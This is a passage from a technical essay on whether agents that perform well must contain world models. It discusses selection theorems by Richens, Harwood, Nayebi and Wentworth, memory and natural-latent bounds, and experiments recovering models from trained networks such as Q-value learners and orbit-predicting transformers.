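| All goals up to depth 50 | 2 to the power of 10¹⁵⁰⁵ | Every transition probability, with an error of order 1/√n |
| All two-branch goals of depth 50 | 10³⁰¹⁰ | Every transition probability, with an error of order (log n)/n |
| The diagnostic goals used to prove Theorem 1 | About 100,000 | The same as in the first row |
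| All one-step goals | About a million from each state | No limit on any transition probability |

The first two rows make the premise look much harder to meet than it needs to be. The proof of Theorem 1 uses only the diagnostic goals, which number on the order of n|A||S|², and this gives the 100,000. The exact count is nearer 50,000 because each attempt uses two sub-goals. Richens and colleagues note that the observer can find the switching point by repeatedly halving the range of thresholds. That takes about five questions per transition, or 10,000 in all.

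Offered r successes in a row or s failures in a row, an optimal agent goes for the successes when $p^r$ is larger than $(1-p)^s$, which happens when

$$\frac{r}{s}\;<\;\frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln p}.$$

The observer fixes s at 25 and raises r. For p = 0.3 the right-hand side is 0.296, so the agent still prefers the successes at r = 7 but switches to the failures at r = 8. This places p between 0.29 and 0.31. The counting goals with 25 attempts would give an estimate of 0.28.

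Using two-branch goals reduces what the theorem assumes from doubly to singly exponential, but the observer still has to ask roughly as many questions as with counting goals. Two-branch goals are much simpler to write down, because in the formal language of these papers a counting goal with 25 attempts has to list all 33 million possible sequences of the door opening or staying shut, while a two-branch goal lists only two. For an imperfect agent, Cifuentes's proof uses goals about three times as deep.

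### Whether ordinary tasks ask the same questions

Few training tasks look like these goals. An engineer might reward a robot for opening a door, but would be unlikely to reward it for pressing a blue button and then opening the door at most 12 times in 25 attempts, with no deadline. Harwood and colleagues consider the assumption valid but find the class of goals unnatural. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of tasks, including quite different kinds, would also be sufficient, and leave identifying them to future work.

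Ordinary tasks can supply the same information when they force a choice between risks. Suppose a delivery robot can go through the sticky door or take a lift that works 90% of the time. If the robot always makes the better choice and it picks the door, then p is at least 0.9. Ten thousand more deliveries with the same lift would only give the same bound. A lift whose reliability varied would serve the same purpose as Nayebi's lottery tickets. If its reliability changed from day to day, ranging from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points, and the robot knew the figure each morning, the robot's choices would place p within an interval of width 0.1.

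No amount of extra training on the same choice therefore forces the agent to learn a better model. The reliabilities of the alternatives have to vary around the true value of p. If a door opens 80% of the time, an agent needs only a rough estimate of p to choose correctly between it and lifts that work 10%, 20% or 30% of the time.

### One goal, pursued perfectly

Harwood and colleagues' theorem about a single reward function covers the narrow extreme. The reward depends only on the state, and the policy has no memory, so it assigns one action to each state. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ such policies, or about 10¹⁴.

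The observer starts with a uniform prior, under which all environments are equally likely. Almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy, and Harwood and colleagues prove that each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. If two policies choose different actions in some state, swapping the effects of those actions turns an environment where the first policy is optimal into one where the second is. Learning which policy is optimal therefore shrinks the set of possible environments by a factor of 5²⁰, which is worth

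$$|S|\log_2|A| \;=\; 20\log_2 5 \;\approx\; 46 \text{ bits}.$$

This environment has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free transition probabilities. There are only 5²⁰ policies of this kind, so a policy can carry at most about 46 bits, or 0.024 bits per probability. One yes-or-no answer about each probability could carry 1,900 bits in total. The gap is wider with 1,000 states, where a policy can carry about 2,300 bits for 5 million probabilities.

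In a smaller case with two states, two actions and a reward in one of the states, the policy carries two bits, one for each state. Each bit indicates which action is more likely to lead to the reward from that state. Seeing the policy reduces the average error in the observer's best guess of each transition probability from 0.25 to 0.20.

The theorem even covers an agent that maximises reward over a single step, as long as it might start in any state. This is compatible with the result that nothing about transition probabilities can be inferred from one-step goals, because Harwood and colleagues measure the average reduction in uncertainty under a prior, while Richens and colleagues ask for a guaranteed bound without a prior. For example, learning that blue works better than red makes a high probability for blue more plausible, but doesn't rule out any value.

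The uniform prior matters because it gives zero probability to environments where two actions have exactly the same effect. Real environments contain many such ties, since most actions do nothing most of the time. If the choice of action made no difference in 15 of the 20 states, and the agent chose at random in those states, its policy would carry about 12 bits instead of 46. Harwood and colleagues extend the theorem to other priors that treat all actions alike, but the theorem still requires a unique optimal policy in almost every environment.

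Exact optimality is a more serious restriction. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a nearly optimal policy must carry, but under their uniform prior, a policy that always takes the same action, and so carries no information, can be nearly optimal in a large environment. With 1,000 states, a typical action spreads its probability thinly over all of them, so every action leads to nearly the same average reward. If the rewards are evenly spread between 0 and 1, an arbitrary action earns about 0.50 at the next step, and the best of five earns about 0.51. Always taking the same action therefore falls only about 2% short. With 20 states, the shortfall is about 13%.

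In the larger environment, the guaranteed information drops from 2,300 bits at zero shortfall to nothing at a shortfall of about 2%. This is close to the sudden loss that an optimality theorem always leaves possible. The drop is partly due to the uniform prior, which makes actions matter very little. In an environment where a wrong action greatly reduces performance, a small shortfall would exclude more policies.

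### Competence in one part of the world

Most agents are competent only in some situations. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of Theorem 1 for such agents. An affordance is a state-action pair in which the action does what the agent intends. A robot hand next to a block can pick it up, but a hand across the room cannot, so picking up the block is an affordance only in the first case. A partial world model predicts the results of afforded actions only.

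The theorem compares the agent with the best agent that has the same affordances. On any given task, the agent's success probability may fall short by more than ζ, provided that the chance of this is less than v and that its failures on different tasks are independent. (Khetarpal and colleagues write δ for v, which is not the failure rate.) For tasks of depth n, the error in a recovered transition probability then satisfies

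$$P(\text{error}\ge\varphi+\varepsilon)\;\le\;\frac{\rho^{\,n\varepsilon}}{1-\rho},\qquad \varphi=\frac12\sqrt{\frac{1+\zeta}{n(1-\zeta)}},\qquad \rho=2\sqrt{v(1-v)}.$$

With n = 100, ζ = 0.1 and v = 0.05, φ is 0.055, and the chance of an error above 0.105 is less than 3%. If v rises to 0.2, the chance of an error above 0.26 is at most 5%, and at v = 0.5 there is no guarantee.

Unlike Theorem 1, this result allows an agent to fail completely on some goals, because the independence assumption lets the correct answers outweigh the mistakes. But real mistakes often share a cause. The robot that acts as if a door opened 55% of the time, when the true figure is 50%, loses its bets at a block of neighbouring thresholds, and its other answers cannot correct for these losses.

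An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 state-action pairs. If the agent has affordances in 30 of them, the theorem covers 570 of the 1,900 free transition probabilities and places no limit on the rest. Within those 30 pairs, the agent must still be competent at the full range of tasks up to depth n. A robot that only stacks red blocks in one order therefore doesn't meet the theorem's premise, even for red blocks.

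Partial models can also make search much faster, which is a practical reason to expect them in capable systems. If a task requires one particular sequence of five actions, random search over 20 actions takes 3.2 million tries on average, while search over four afforded actions takes about 1,000. In a small simulated test with three blocks, Khetarpal and colleagues found that a language model restricted to afforded actions reached a reward within the permitted four search runs, while the unrestricted model never did. The restricted search can succeed only if the afforded actions include every necessary one.

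### Distinctions that no task tests

Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* states the general principle that no theorem can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. If two environments call for the same behaviour on every tested goal, one policy is optimal in both, and nobody can work out from that policy which environment the agent is in. Requiring better performance would not settle this, because the policy is already optimal.

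A recent system performs well on a task that only requires comparing options. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a network called ForeCritic to judge which of two machine-learning programs will score higher, without running them or generating a prediction of what a run would produce. On 12,438 new pairs from the 26 tasks used in training, it picked the better program 79.4% of the time, compared with 53–62% for general-purpose language models. They also prove that predicting the run first cannot improve on the best direct choice from the same information. ForeCritic may still compute something like a prediction internally, but its success doesn't establish that it does.

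In an example from the same paper, one program always scores 0.6, and another scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and zero otherwise. A perfect judge of winners picks the second program because it wins more often, although its average score is only 0.31. Lee and colleagues use the example to distinguish between estimating the chance of winning and estimating the expected score. A system trained only to estimate the chance of winning may not be able to estimate the expected score, and it would choose badly if someone used it to get high average scores.

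A narrowly trained system's success rules out worlds in which the same behaviour would have done worse than testers observed. The delivery robot's choice rules out worlds where the door is less reliable than the lift, and the single-reward agent's policy rules out worlds where some other action would have been better. The success of the system that keeps to the left wall rules out mazes with loops that would have trapped it. The absence of such loops is a fact about its environment, and the system can depend on it without having a map of any maze.

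## From information in behaviour to mechanism inside the system

Broader tasks require a policy to carry more information about its environment, but they don't determine how the system stores or uses that information. Suppose a ferry can enter a harbour only at high tide. From a few weeks of its timetable, anyone could work out that high tides come about 12 hours and 25 minutes apart. The timetable contains accurate information about the tides, but no part of it is a model of them, and the crew can follow it without knowing why the times shift every day.

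Richens and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 establishes the existence of a world model encoded in the agent's policy, "not its specific use" in planning or anything else. Their recovery procedure takes only the policy as input, so it returns the same world model for a planner and for a look-up table that copies the planner's choices. A better error bound would not distinguish the two, because even if ε were zero, the procedure would return the exact transition probabilities in both cases.

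Even if the agent uses a model, the procedure may not recover it, because the procedure estimates the true environment. In a variant of the theorem, Richens and colleagues require the agent to come within δ of the best success rate according to its own model. The procedure then recovers that model with the same error bound. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model, which a selection theorem is supposed to prove.

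Wentworth does not count behavioural equivalence and asks instead for modules with narrow interfaces. The requirement allows for noise, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory, as long as almost no useful information bypasses the interface. A theorem that proves such modules exist needs an assumption about more than the system's performance, for example about its size, speed or memory.

### A plan without a stored model

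In reply to Wentworth, Alex Flint described a system that models and plans but never keeps a world model in memory. It starts with an arbitrary plan. In each round it samples some candidate world models, gives more weight to those that fit its observations, adjusts the plan slightly to work better in them, and then discards the models. Flint argued from convergence proofs for stochastic gradient descent (the step-by-step method that trains most neural networks) that the plan should end up the same as if the system had first worked out a probability for every world model and then planned with all of them.

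For example, a baker pays 1 for each loaf, sells it for 4, and throws away whatever is left. In each round the baker imagines a level of demand for tomorrow, favouring levels that fit past sales. If the imagined demand exceeds the planned number of loaves, one more loaf would have earned 3, so the baker raises the plan by three small steps. Otherwise one more loaf would have wasted 1, and the baker lowers the plan by one step. With ever smaller steps, the plan settles at the number x where

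$$3\,P(\text{demand}>x)=P(\text{demand}\le x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\text{demand}\le x)=\tfrac34.$$

If demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the baker ends up with 75 loaves. By then, only the number 75 remains, not the imagined demand levels.

An observer who asked for the baker's plan at many prices could still recover the whole distribution of demand. At a price of 2 the baker plans 50 loaves, the median of demand, and at a price of 10 he plans 90, the 90th percentile. The policy therefore determines a world model in the sense of Theorem 1, even though the baker's notes never contained one.

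Another reader of the exchange asked whether the modelling was still separate, since something has to generate the candidates and score them. That is a fair point about this version, which has a recognisable modelling step but no stored result for the planner to consult. Flint suspected that one could entangle modelling and planning further, until nobody could say objectively whether the system was forming a world model.

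Flint also conceded that the construction generally takes more computation, and thought it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version has to separate modelling from planning. The baker example shows why this might be true. If each plan takes 10,000 rounds, the interleaved method takes ten million rounds for 1,000 different prices. A baker who spends 10,000 rounds on one table of demand, and then looks up the right percentile for each price, needs only about 11,000 steps. The table saves nothing when there is only one price, so the efficiency argument, like the recovery theorems, depends on the range of goals.

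A second example of Flint's supports the same point. A central computer sends out simple robots every day and makes more copies of whichever ones collected the most of some resource. It is hard to locate a world model or a planner in this system. To speed it up, engineers could train a predictor on video from the robots to estimate how well any robot program would do, then search for programs with high estimates. The computer would then have an obvious world model and search process, added to do the same job faster. Flint still suspected that this is only one of several ways to organise information for action. Another commenter suggested that a powerful system might translate its task into a more abstract problem and search there, in which case the search would not run on a model of the world.

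Nobody in the exchange offered a proof, and the argument does not apply directly to neural networks. Many networks do a fixed amount of computation per step, and training does not reward them for using less. Such a network may have too few layers to run 10,000 rounds when it acts, but training could have run the rounds beforehand and stored only the finished plans in the weights.

### What a memory has to keep apart

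Some finite bounds do concern the inside of a system. The past can affect an agent's present choice only through its memory and what it can currently observe. This makes it possible to calculate how much a bad memory hurts the agent's performance.

Suppose a robot is in a corridor that looks the same whether it came in past a green sign or a red one. The door ahead opens with probability 0.9 after a green sign and 0.1 after a red one. If the robot's memory is in the same state in both cases, it bets on the door opening with the same probability q. It then bets on the less likely outcome with probability 1−q after green and q after red, which averages one half whatever q is. By the one-step identity for bets, always betting on the less likely outcome when the other has probability 0.9 gives a failure rate of 0.89. The robot's average failure rate over the two cases is therefore at least 0.44.

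Nayebi generalises this in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. Draw a pair of histories that end in the same observation, and draw a test. Let Q be the probability that the agent's memory merges the two histories even though the test has opposite right answers for them, each of which wins with probability at least ½+γ. Then

$$\bar\delta\;\ge\;Q\cdot\frac{c(\gamma)}{2},\qquad c(\gamma)=\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

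Here δ̄ averages over both histories in each pair. The last column below shows how much merging is compatible with δ̄ = 0.02.

| Chance that the right bet wins | Average failure rate on a merged pair | Largest possible Q at δ̄ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 12% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 4.5% |

This bound holds without an asymptotic limit, and its constants are small. It restricts what the agent can forget but does little to restrict how the agent organises what it remembers. Even a complete look-up table satisfies the bound, because a system that records its entire history never merges different histories.

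Nayebi's corollary on modularity divides the tests into blocks, such as navigation, doors and fire alarms. The overall failure rate is a weighted average of the rates in the blocks, so a block that makes up a share $p_i$ of the tests can have a failure rate of at most δ̄/$p_i$. Applying the memory theorem within each block gives

$$Q_i\;\le\;\frac{2\bar\delta}{p_i\,c(\gamma)}.$$

Suppose 90% of the tests are about navigation, 9% about doors and 1% about fire alarms. With an average failure rate of δ̄ = 0.02 and right bets that win 90% of the time, the limits on Q are 5% for navigation and 50% for doors. For fire alarms the formula gives 450%, which rules nothing out, so the robot could forget everything about them. Bringing the fire alarm limit below 100% would require δ̄ to be under 0.0044.

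Nayebi calls this result informational modularity, but a system can satisfy it without having modules in Wentworth's sense. If the robot has to remember three yes-or-no facts, one for each block, it could store them as a single number from 0 to 7 using a scrambled code. The memory would preserve every distinction in every block, but no part of it would be specific to one block.

A related corollary covers agents whose situation switches between regimes that require opposite bets. Their memory has to track the regime wherever the regime matters. With two regimes, one bit of memory is enough, as it was for the drone with swapped controls. Nayebi compares variables that track the regime to functional primitives of emotion, without committing to any theory of emotion.

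### When two memories have to agree

In the most ambitious of these corollaries, Nayebi proves that two agents that face the same tests must have the same memory up to relabelling, so the state of one memory determines the state of the other. If this held for trained networks, studying one would reveal a lot about the others.

The result requires both agents' failure rates to go to zero. At a failure rate of 0.02, one robot could forget some of the signs it has passed while another forgets which floor it is on. Both would satisfy the bound on merging, but neither robot's memory would determine the other's.

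Memory must also be minimal, meaning that an agent merges any two histories that no test can confidently distinguish. Without this condition, one robot could remember the time of day, and nobody could recover that from the other robot's memory.

The limit in this idealisation is easy to relax. Adding the two agents' bounds on Q shows that, in at most a fraction $2(\bar\delta_1+\bar\delta_2)/c(\gamma)$ of draws, exactly one agent merges a pair that the test separates. If both failure rates are 0.02 and right bets win 90% of the time, the bound is 9%. The limit still matters for distinctions that come up in one test out of a million, because forgetting them barely raises an agent's failure rate. Minimality is harder to replace, and assuming it for trained networks is as doubtful here as in Wentworth's repair of the Good Regulator theorem.

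Minimality has the same role in *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025), which studies how to build simulated worlds for testing AI agents. An agent knows its world only through what it observes after each action, and many different world models can produce the same observations. For example, a light that alternates between red and green could have two internal states or run on a clock that counts from 0 to 3. Merging states that behave alike can often shrink a model, as when the clock's four states reduce to two. For some environments, though, merging leaves a model that is larger than necessary. Shrinking it further requires "probabilities" that may be negative, and negative values can't be used to simulate the hidden states.

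Rosas and colleagues do find a unique answer for models that an agent could compute from its own past. The smallest such model puts two histories in the same state exactly when they give the same probabilities for all future observations under every sequence of actions. They conclude that refining an optimal predictor's beliefs must lead to this model, whatever world model the agent started with.

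Their results assume perfect reconstruction, and they leave approximate versions to future work. An approximate model can need far fewer states than an exact one. After 1,000 flips of a coin with an unknown bias, there are 1,001 possible numbers of heads, and each gives a different probability for the next flip, so the exact model needs 1,001 states. A system that can tolerate an error of 0.05 in that probability needs only about a dozen. Two such systems can group the numbers of heads into states differently, and then neither system's state determines the other's.

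### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) presents a theorem about shared concepts that tolerates errors and does not require both systems to be minimal. In its setting, two agents make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. The theorem gives conditions under which one agent's latent must be a function of the other's.

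Let two well-separated portions of a gas at equilibrium have detailed molecular states X₁ and X₂. Once you know the temperature, learning one state gives you almost no further information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. You can also estimate the temperature very precisely from either state alone, which they call redundancy. A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent.

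Both conditions can hold approximately, with errors in bits. The mediation error $e_{\text{med}}$ is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once the latent is known. The redundancy error $e_{\text{red}}$ is the uncertainty that remains about the latent for someone who sees only X₁ or only X₂, whichever is larger. Now take any latent Λ that approximately mediates and any latent Λ′ that is approximately redundant. Their main theorem gives, for two observables,

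$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\;\le\;e_{\text{med}}+2e_{\text{red}}.$$

The left-hand side is the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ. Part of it would remain even given X₁ as well, and redundancy limits this part to $e_{\text{red}}$. The rest is the information that X₁ adds about Λ′ when Λ is already known. Since X₂ determines Λ′ up to another $e_{\text{red}}$, X₁ can add at most $e_{\text{red}}$ more about Λ′ than it adds about X₂, and mediation limits what it adds about X₂ to $e_{\text{med}}$. The constants are small because the errors only add.

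Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates perfectly between the two batches. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side in the first, so by the theorem, the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately lowers this bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own majority exactly. The actual uncertainty given the bias is about 0.04 bits.

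Here, one variable "determines" another only in the sense that little entropy remains in the second once the first is known. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* points out that this definition may not imply that some function of the first variable usually equals the second. However, a standard inequality shows that the best guess of the second variable from the first is wrong with a probability of at most half the remaining entropy in bits. An entropy of 0.12 bits therefore means an error at most 6% of the time.

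So if one agent's concept is a natural latent, any other agent whose latents explain the connection between the same two observables must have the information in that concept. The other agent's latents can contain any amount of extra detail. This makes the theorem more suitable for neural networks than Nayebi's convergence result, though its premises are also demanding. The two agents must make identical predictions about the observables, and the error terms don't cover disagreements. Some pairs of observables have no natural latent. The proven error also grows with the number of observables, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500.

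The theorem also assumes that both agents have generative models with latents, whereas a selection theorem would have to derive this from performance. Its conclusion is again about information. An agent's latent could be a complete record of X₁, which trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. The temperature is a function of that record, but the agent may never have calculated it.

### How large the constants can get

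The constants are much worse for stochastic natural latents, a looser kind for which each observable only has to make the other uninformative about the latent. Suppose a bathroom mirror fogs up above roughly the same temperature at which your goosebumps disappear. Once you have seen the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin, so the temperature is a stochastic natural latent. It fails the redundancy condition above because you can't work out the exact temperature from either observable. The variable "warm or cold" is a deterministic natural latent, because you can tell its value from either one.

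Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data than deterministic ones, so Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that wherever a stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one exists with comparable error. They published a proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found a fatal flaw in one step, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. A year after the first attempt, Lorell published a machine-checked proof that the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. Others have since lowered this factor to 96, and it cannot be less than about 1.95.

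The usefulness of such a constant depends on how much information the observables share. A latent that never varies has no redundancy error, and its mediation error equals all the information the observables share. If they share one bit, this latent already meets any guarantee of one bit or more, so such a guarantee is vacuous. For the guarantee to be informative in that case, the stochastic latent's total error must be below the following values.

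| Constant C | Error below which the guarantee is informative |
|---|---|
| 1,771 | 0.0006 bits |
| 96 | 0.010 bits |
| 1.95 | 0.51 bits |

All three constants give the same result in the limit of zero error, but the first two would usually give no guarantee for an approximate concept in a trained network.

### Search and goals

These finite bounds limit the error of a recoverable world model, the distinctions that a memory can lose, or the uncertainty about one latent given another. None of them shows that a system contains a search process. Given Flint's construction, a bound on search would have to establish that every program without a separate search process, including programs nobody has thought of, is too large, too slow or too unreliable to perform as well. A premise about performance alone cannot establish this, because look-up tables also satisfy it.

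The theorems also do not show that a system represents goals of its own. In Theorem 1 the observer gives the agent a goal and watches its response, so the agent needs to respond to goals but not to store any. Inverse reinforcement learning is a separate method for inferring a goal from behaviour. Richens and colleagues explain that it uses the policy and the environment to infer the goal, whereas they use the policy and the goal to infer the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning usually needs the optimal policy in several environments to determine the goal fully.

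The baker's plan to bake 75 loaves is right at a price of 4 if demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and also at a price of 2 if demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 150. An observer who sees only the plan can't tell which combination of expected demand and price led to it. An observer who also knew what demand the baker expected could work out the price, but the baker may have thrown away every record of the price after settling on 75.

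## Experiments on trained agents and networks

To find out what a particular network has learned, which the theorems cannot establish, experimenters can train it, measure its performance and then look for a world model. Some have run the theorems' recovery procedures on agents that violate the premises. Others have tested whether networks that perform very well rely on a coherent world model.

### Agents that already had a model

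Richens and colleagues tested their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing, but the procedure still recovered fairly accurate models. Their average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed at or below 0.04.

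The experiment seems to show that the theorem's conclusion can hold when its premise fails, but it used only agents that already had a world model. Appendix D of the paper describes the agent as "model based". Each agent took between 500 and 10,000 random steps, estimated the transition probabilities from the results, and used those estimates to plan. When the procedure offered it a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures, the agent used its model to calculate which was more likely. The experiment could therefore only test how well the procedure recovers such a model from an agent's choices.

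It reads it very well, as the average errors show.

| Random steps the agent learned from | Questions up to depth 10 | Up to depth 100 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Longer runs help at first, but the error soon levels off because the questions begin to require more precision than the agent's own estimates have. After 10,000 steps, an agent has tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. If an action has five equally likely outcomes, 100 tries leave an average error of about 0.032 in each estimated probability, almost exactly the error in the table. The procedure therefore adds hardly anything to the agent's own sampling error.

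Sampling also accounts for much of the 1/√n curve. Twenty times as much experience cuts the error at depth 600 by a factor of five, close to the factor of 4.5 expected from sampling alone. Agents with more experience can also handle deeper goals, so error would fall as depth rises even if depth had no effect of its own.

An agent can fail completely on a goal that depends on a long run of outcomes and still have a good model, because small errors compound over the run. If a door opens half the time but the agent estimates the probability as 0.52, it prefers 110 openings in a row to 100 failures in a row, although the failures are 1,024 times more likely.

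Lu and colleagues used the same kind of agent, with estimates from 4,000 random steps. The transitions that passed their certification had much lower errors than the others, partly because the certification checks their estimates against the true probabilities. A test in a maze with 625 cells is more informative. When the researchers placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent reliably fetched the key and reached the door. When they placed a pen and paper at uncertified ones, the agent often got stuck in loops. The certificate therefore identified which knowledge the agent could rely on, although this agent, too, planned with an explicit model.

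### Networks that learned values instead of a model

In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) ran a test that bears more directly on the objection. Their agents were neural networks trained by a model-free method, without being given a world model or trained to predict the next state. The networks learned Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking an action in a given state, with later rewards counting for less.

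Accurate Q-values have to agree with each other in a way that depends on the environment. For a goal g with reward $r_g$, discount factor β and state values $V_g$,

$$Q_g(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P_{ss'}(a)\,\big[r_g(s')+\beta V_g(s')\big].$$

The Bellman equation relates an action's Q-value to the probabilities of the states it can lead to. Reinforcement learning normally uses experience of the transitions to find the Q-values, but Letcher and colleagues keep the Q-values fixed and solve for the transition probabilities. For example, suppose pressing a button leads to one of two rooms, and the reward plus discounted future value is 0.9 for the first room and 0.4 for the second. If the network's Q-value for pressing the button is 0.6, the probability of reaching the first room must be 0.4. With three possible rooms, one goal isn't enough to determine the probabilities, but a second goal, with different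 values for the rooms, provides the missing equation.

They prove that in a finite environment with random transitions, almost any set with as many goals as there are states determines every transition. The error in the recovered model is at most a constant times the error in the Q-values. This is another finite bound, although the constant grows when the goals are nearly redundant. If every action has only one possible outcome, a single goal is almost always enough.

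The networks needed fewer goals in practice than the worst case requires. One test used a grid of four connected rooms with 68 open cells. Letcher and colleagues recovered a model from each network, used it to plan for goals the network had not trained on, and tested the plans in the true environment.

| Version of the grid | Training goals | Result of planning in the recovered model |
|---|---|---|
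| Every move works | 1 | Optimal |
| Half of all moves veer to one side | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Four cells teleport the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

They also tested a network on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The network learned to bring the arm's fingertip to four target positions and received a reward only on arrival. Its Q-values were poor, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the recovered transitions had an error of only 0.00012. Inaccurate Q-values can still give accurate transitions because there is no reward away from the target, so the value of an action there is just β times the value of the state it leads to. If the network overestimates every value by the same factor, this relation still holds, and the transitions inferred from it are still right.

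Planning in the recovered model also worked for other kinds of goals, such as target joint velocities, even though the network had trained only on positions. Across 42 network sizes, networks that earned more reward had more accurate recovered models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error.

These agents were imperfect and had trained on only four goals, whereas the theorem for this kind of task assumes an infinite set of goals. The theorem's conclusion still held, so its idealised premise was much stronger than necessary in this case. This is the best experimental reply to the objection so far, though there are several reasons for caution.

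The networks may contain information about the transitions because of their training rule rather than because they needed to perform well. The rule repeatedly pushed each Q-value toward the reward plus the discounted value of the state that actually came next, which is the same equation that the recovery method inverts. A network that learned equally good actions by imitating an expert might not contain this information. The correlation across network sizes doesn't settle the question, because a larger network could satisfy the equation better and also earn more reward.

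The recovery method also has built-in assumptions. For Reacher, it starts from a model in which almost nothing changes from one moment to the next. That is already a good guess for an arm simulated in short time steps, so the figure of 0.00012 may make the network look better than it is. The planning results are harder to attribute to this starting point, because a model in which the arm never moves could not be used to steer it. In MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the models recovered from networks trained on positions and on velocities were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true model. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with different goals can contain the same model. It could also mean that the recovery method introduced the same errors into both models.

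A separate planner, not the original network, reached a target velocity, using a model that a second network had extracted. The result concerns information in the Q-values, which reveal more than the actions alone. It does not show whether the original network uses any such model.

### What agents remember at a fork

Yamin and colleagues used a small grid called ForkWorld to test their theorem about memory. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent must reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm, depending on its goal. In half of the episodes the up and down controls are swapped, which the agent can discover only by entering one of the arms.

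Tossing a coin at the fork would succeed half the time. The network without memory succeeded only 19% of the time and often stayed at the fork until time ran out. A network given the last three steps reached 88%, and two recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, reached 75% and 78%.

Yamin and colleagues then trained a probe, a small model that predicts some fact from a network's internal activity. On the first visit to the fork, the probe could not detect whether the controls were swapped. On later visits, it was right 97% to 100% of the time for the networks with memory, and no better than chance for the one without.

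This supports the theorem's main idea, that memory has to distinguish the two cases, more than it supports the bound itself. On the first visit the bound is vacuous, as it was for the drone that had to guess. On later visits the memories do differ, but the bound compares the agent with one that never needs a second visit.

A further test asked how well the memory predicts the next state. Here the best performer did not have the clearest model.

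| Agent | Success rate | Error in predicting the next state at the fork | Error when ignoring the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Last three steps | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent, sees states | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent, sees states and its own actions | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

The comparison is rough because the agents differ in how they visit the fork. An agent that rarely returns to it has a larger share of first visits, when the next state is unpredictable. With eight training runs per agent, the differences in success rate are also uncertain. But within this small group, agents with higher success rates did not have memories that predicted the next state better.

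### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets. The training data covered 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

To test whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, the researchers trained it on 100 small tasks and looked at how it generalised from the little data in each. The right answers depended only on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the network based its generalisations on these quantities, it should have given similar answers for similar values, but it often gave different ones. It also often gave similar answers for very different values.

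They also trained it further to predict the strength of the gravitational force, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's law. One depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

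The form of the data may be part of the explanation. Vafa and colleagues divided each axis into 7,000 cells, each about 0.014 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and gave the network a token for each cell instead of numerical coordinates. In one week, the Sun's gravity moves the Earth only about 0.0145 of that distance away from where last week's motion would have carried it. With weekly data, the effect of the force on a single step is therefore about one cell, and rounding nearly hides it. Fitting an orbit to hundreds of positions averages out the rounding and gives good predictions without calculating any force.

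Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found another problem with the cells. The tokens for neighbouring cells are unrelated at the start of training, so the network has to learn that the cells are close together. The trained network had learned this only roughly. A linear readout of position had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds.

They then trained transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the past positions to keep small errors from building up. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they received as input.

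| Past positions available | Readout of the force (R²) | Readout of the ellipse's shape (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network represents Newton's force when it is given two positions, but when it is given 100 it represents the shape of the orbit, much as Kepler described it, and makes better long-range predictions. Selecting for accuracy alone would therefore favour the network with the worse representation of the force, since its predictions did not require a better one.

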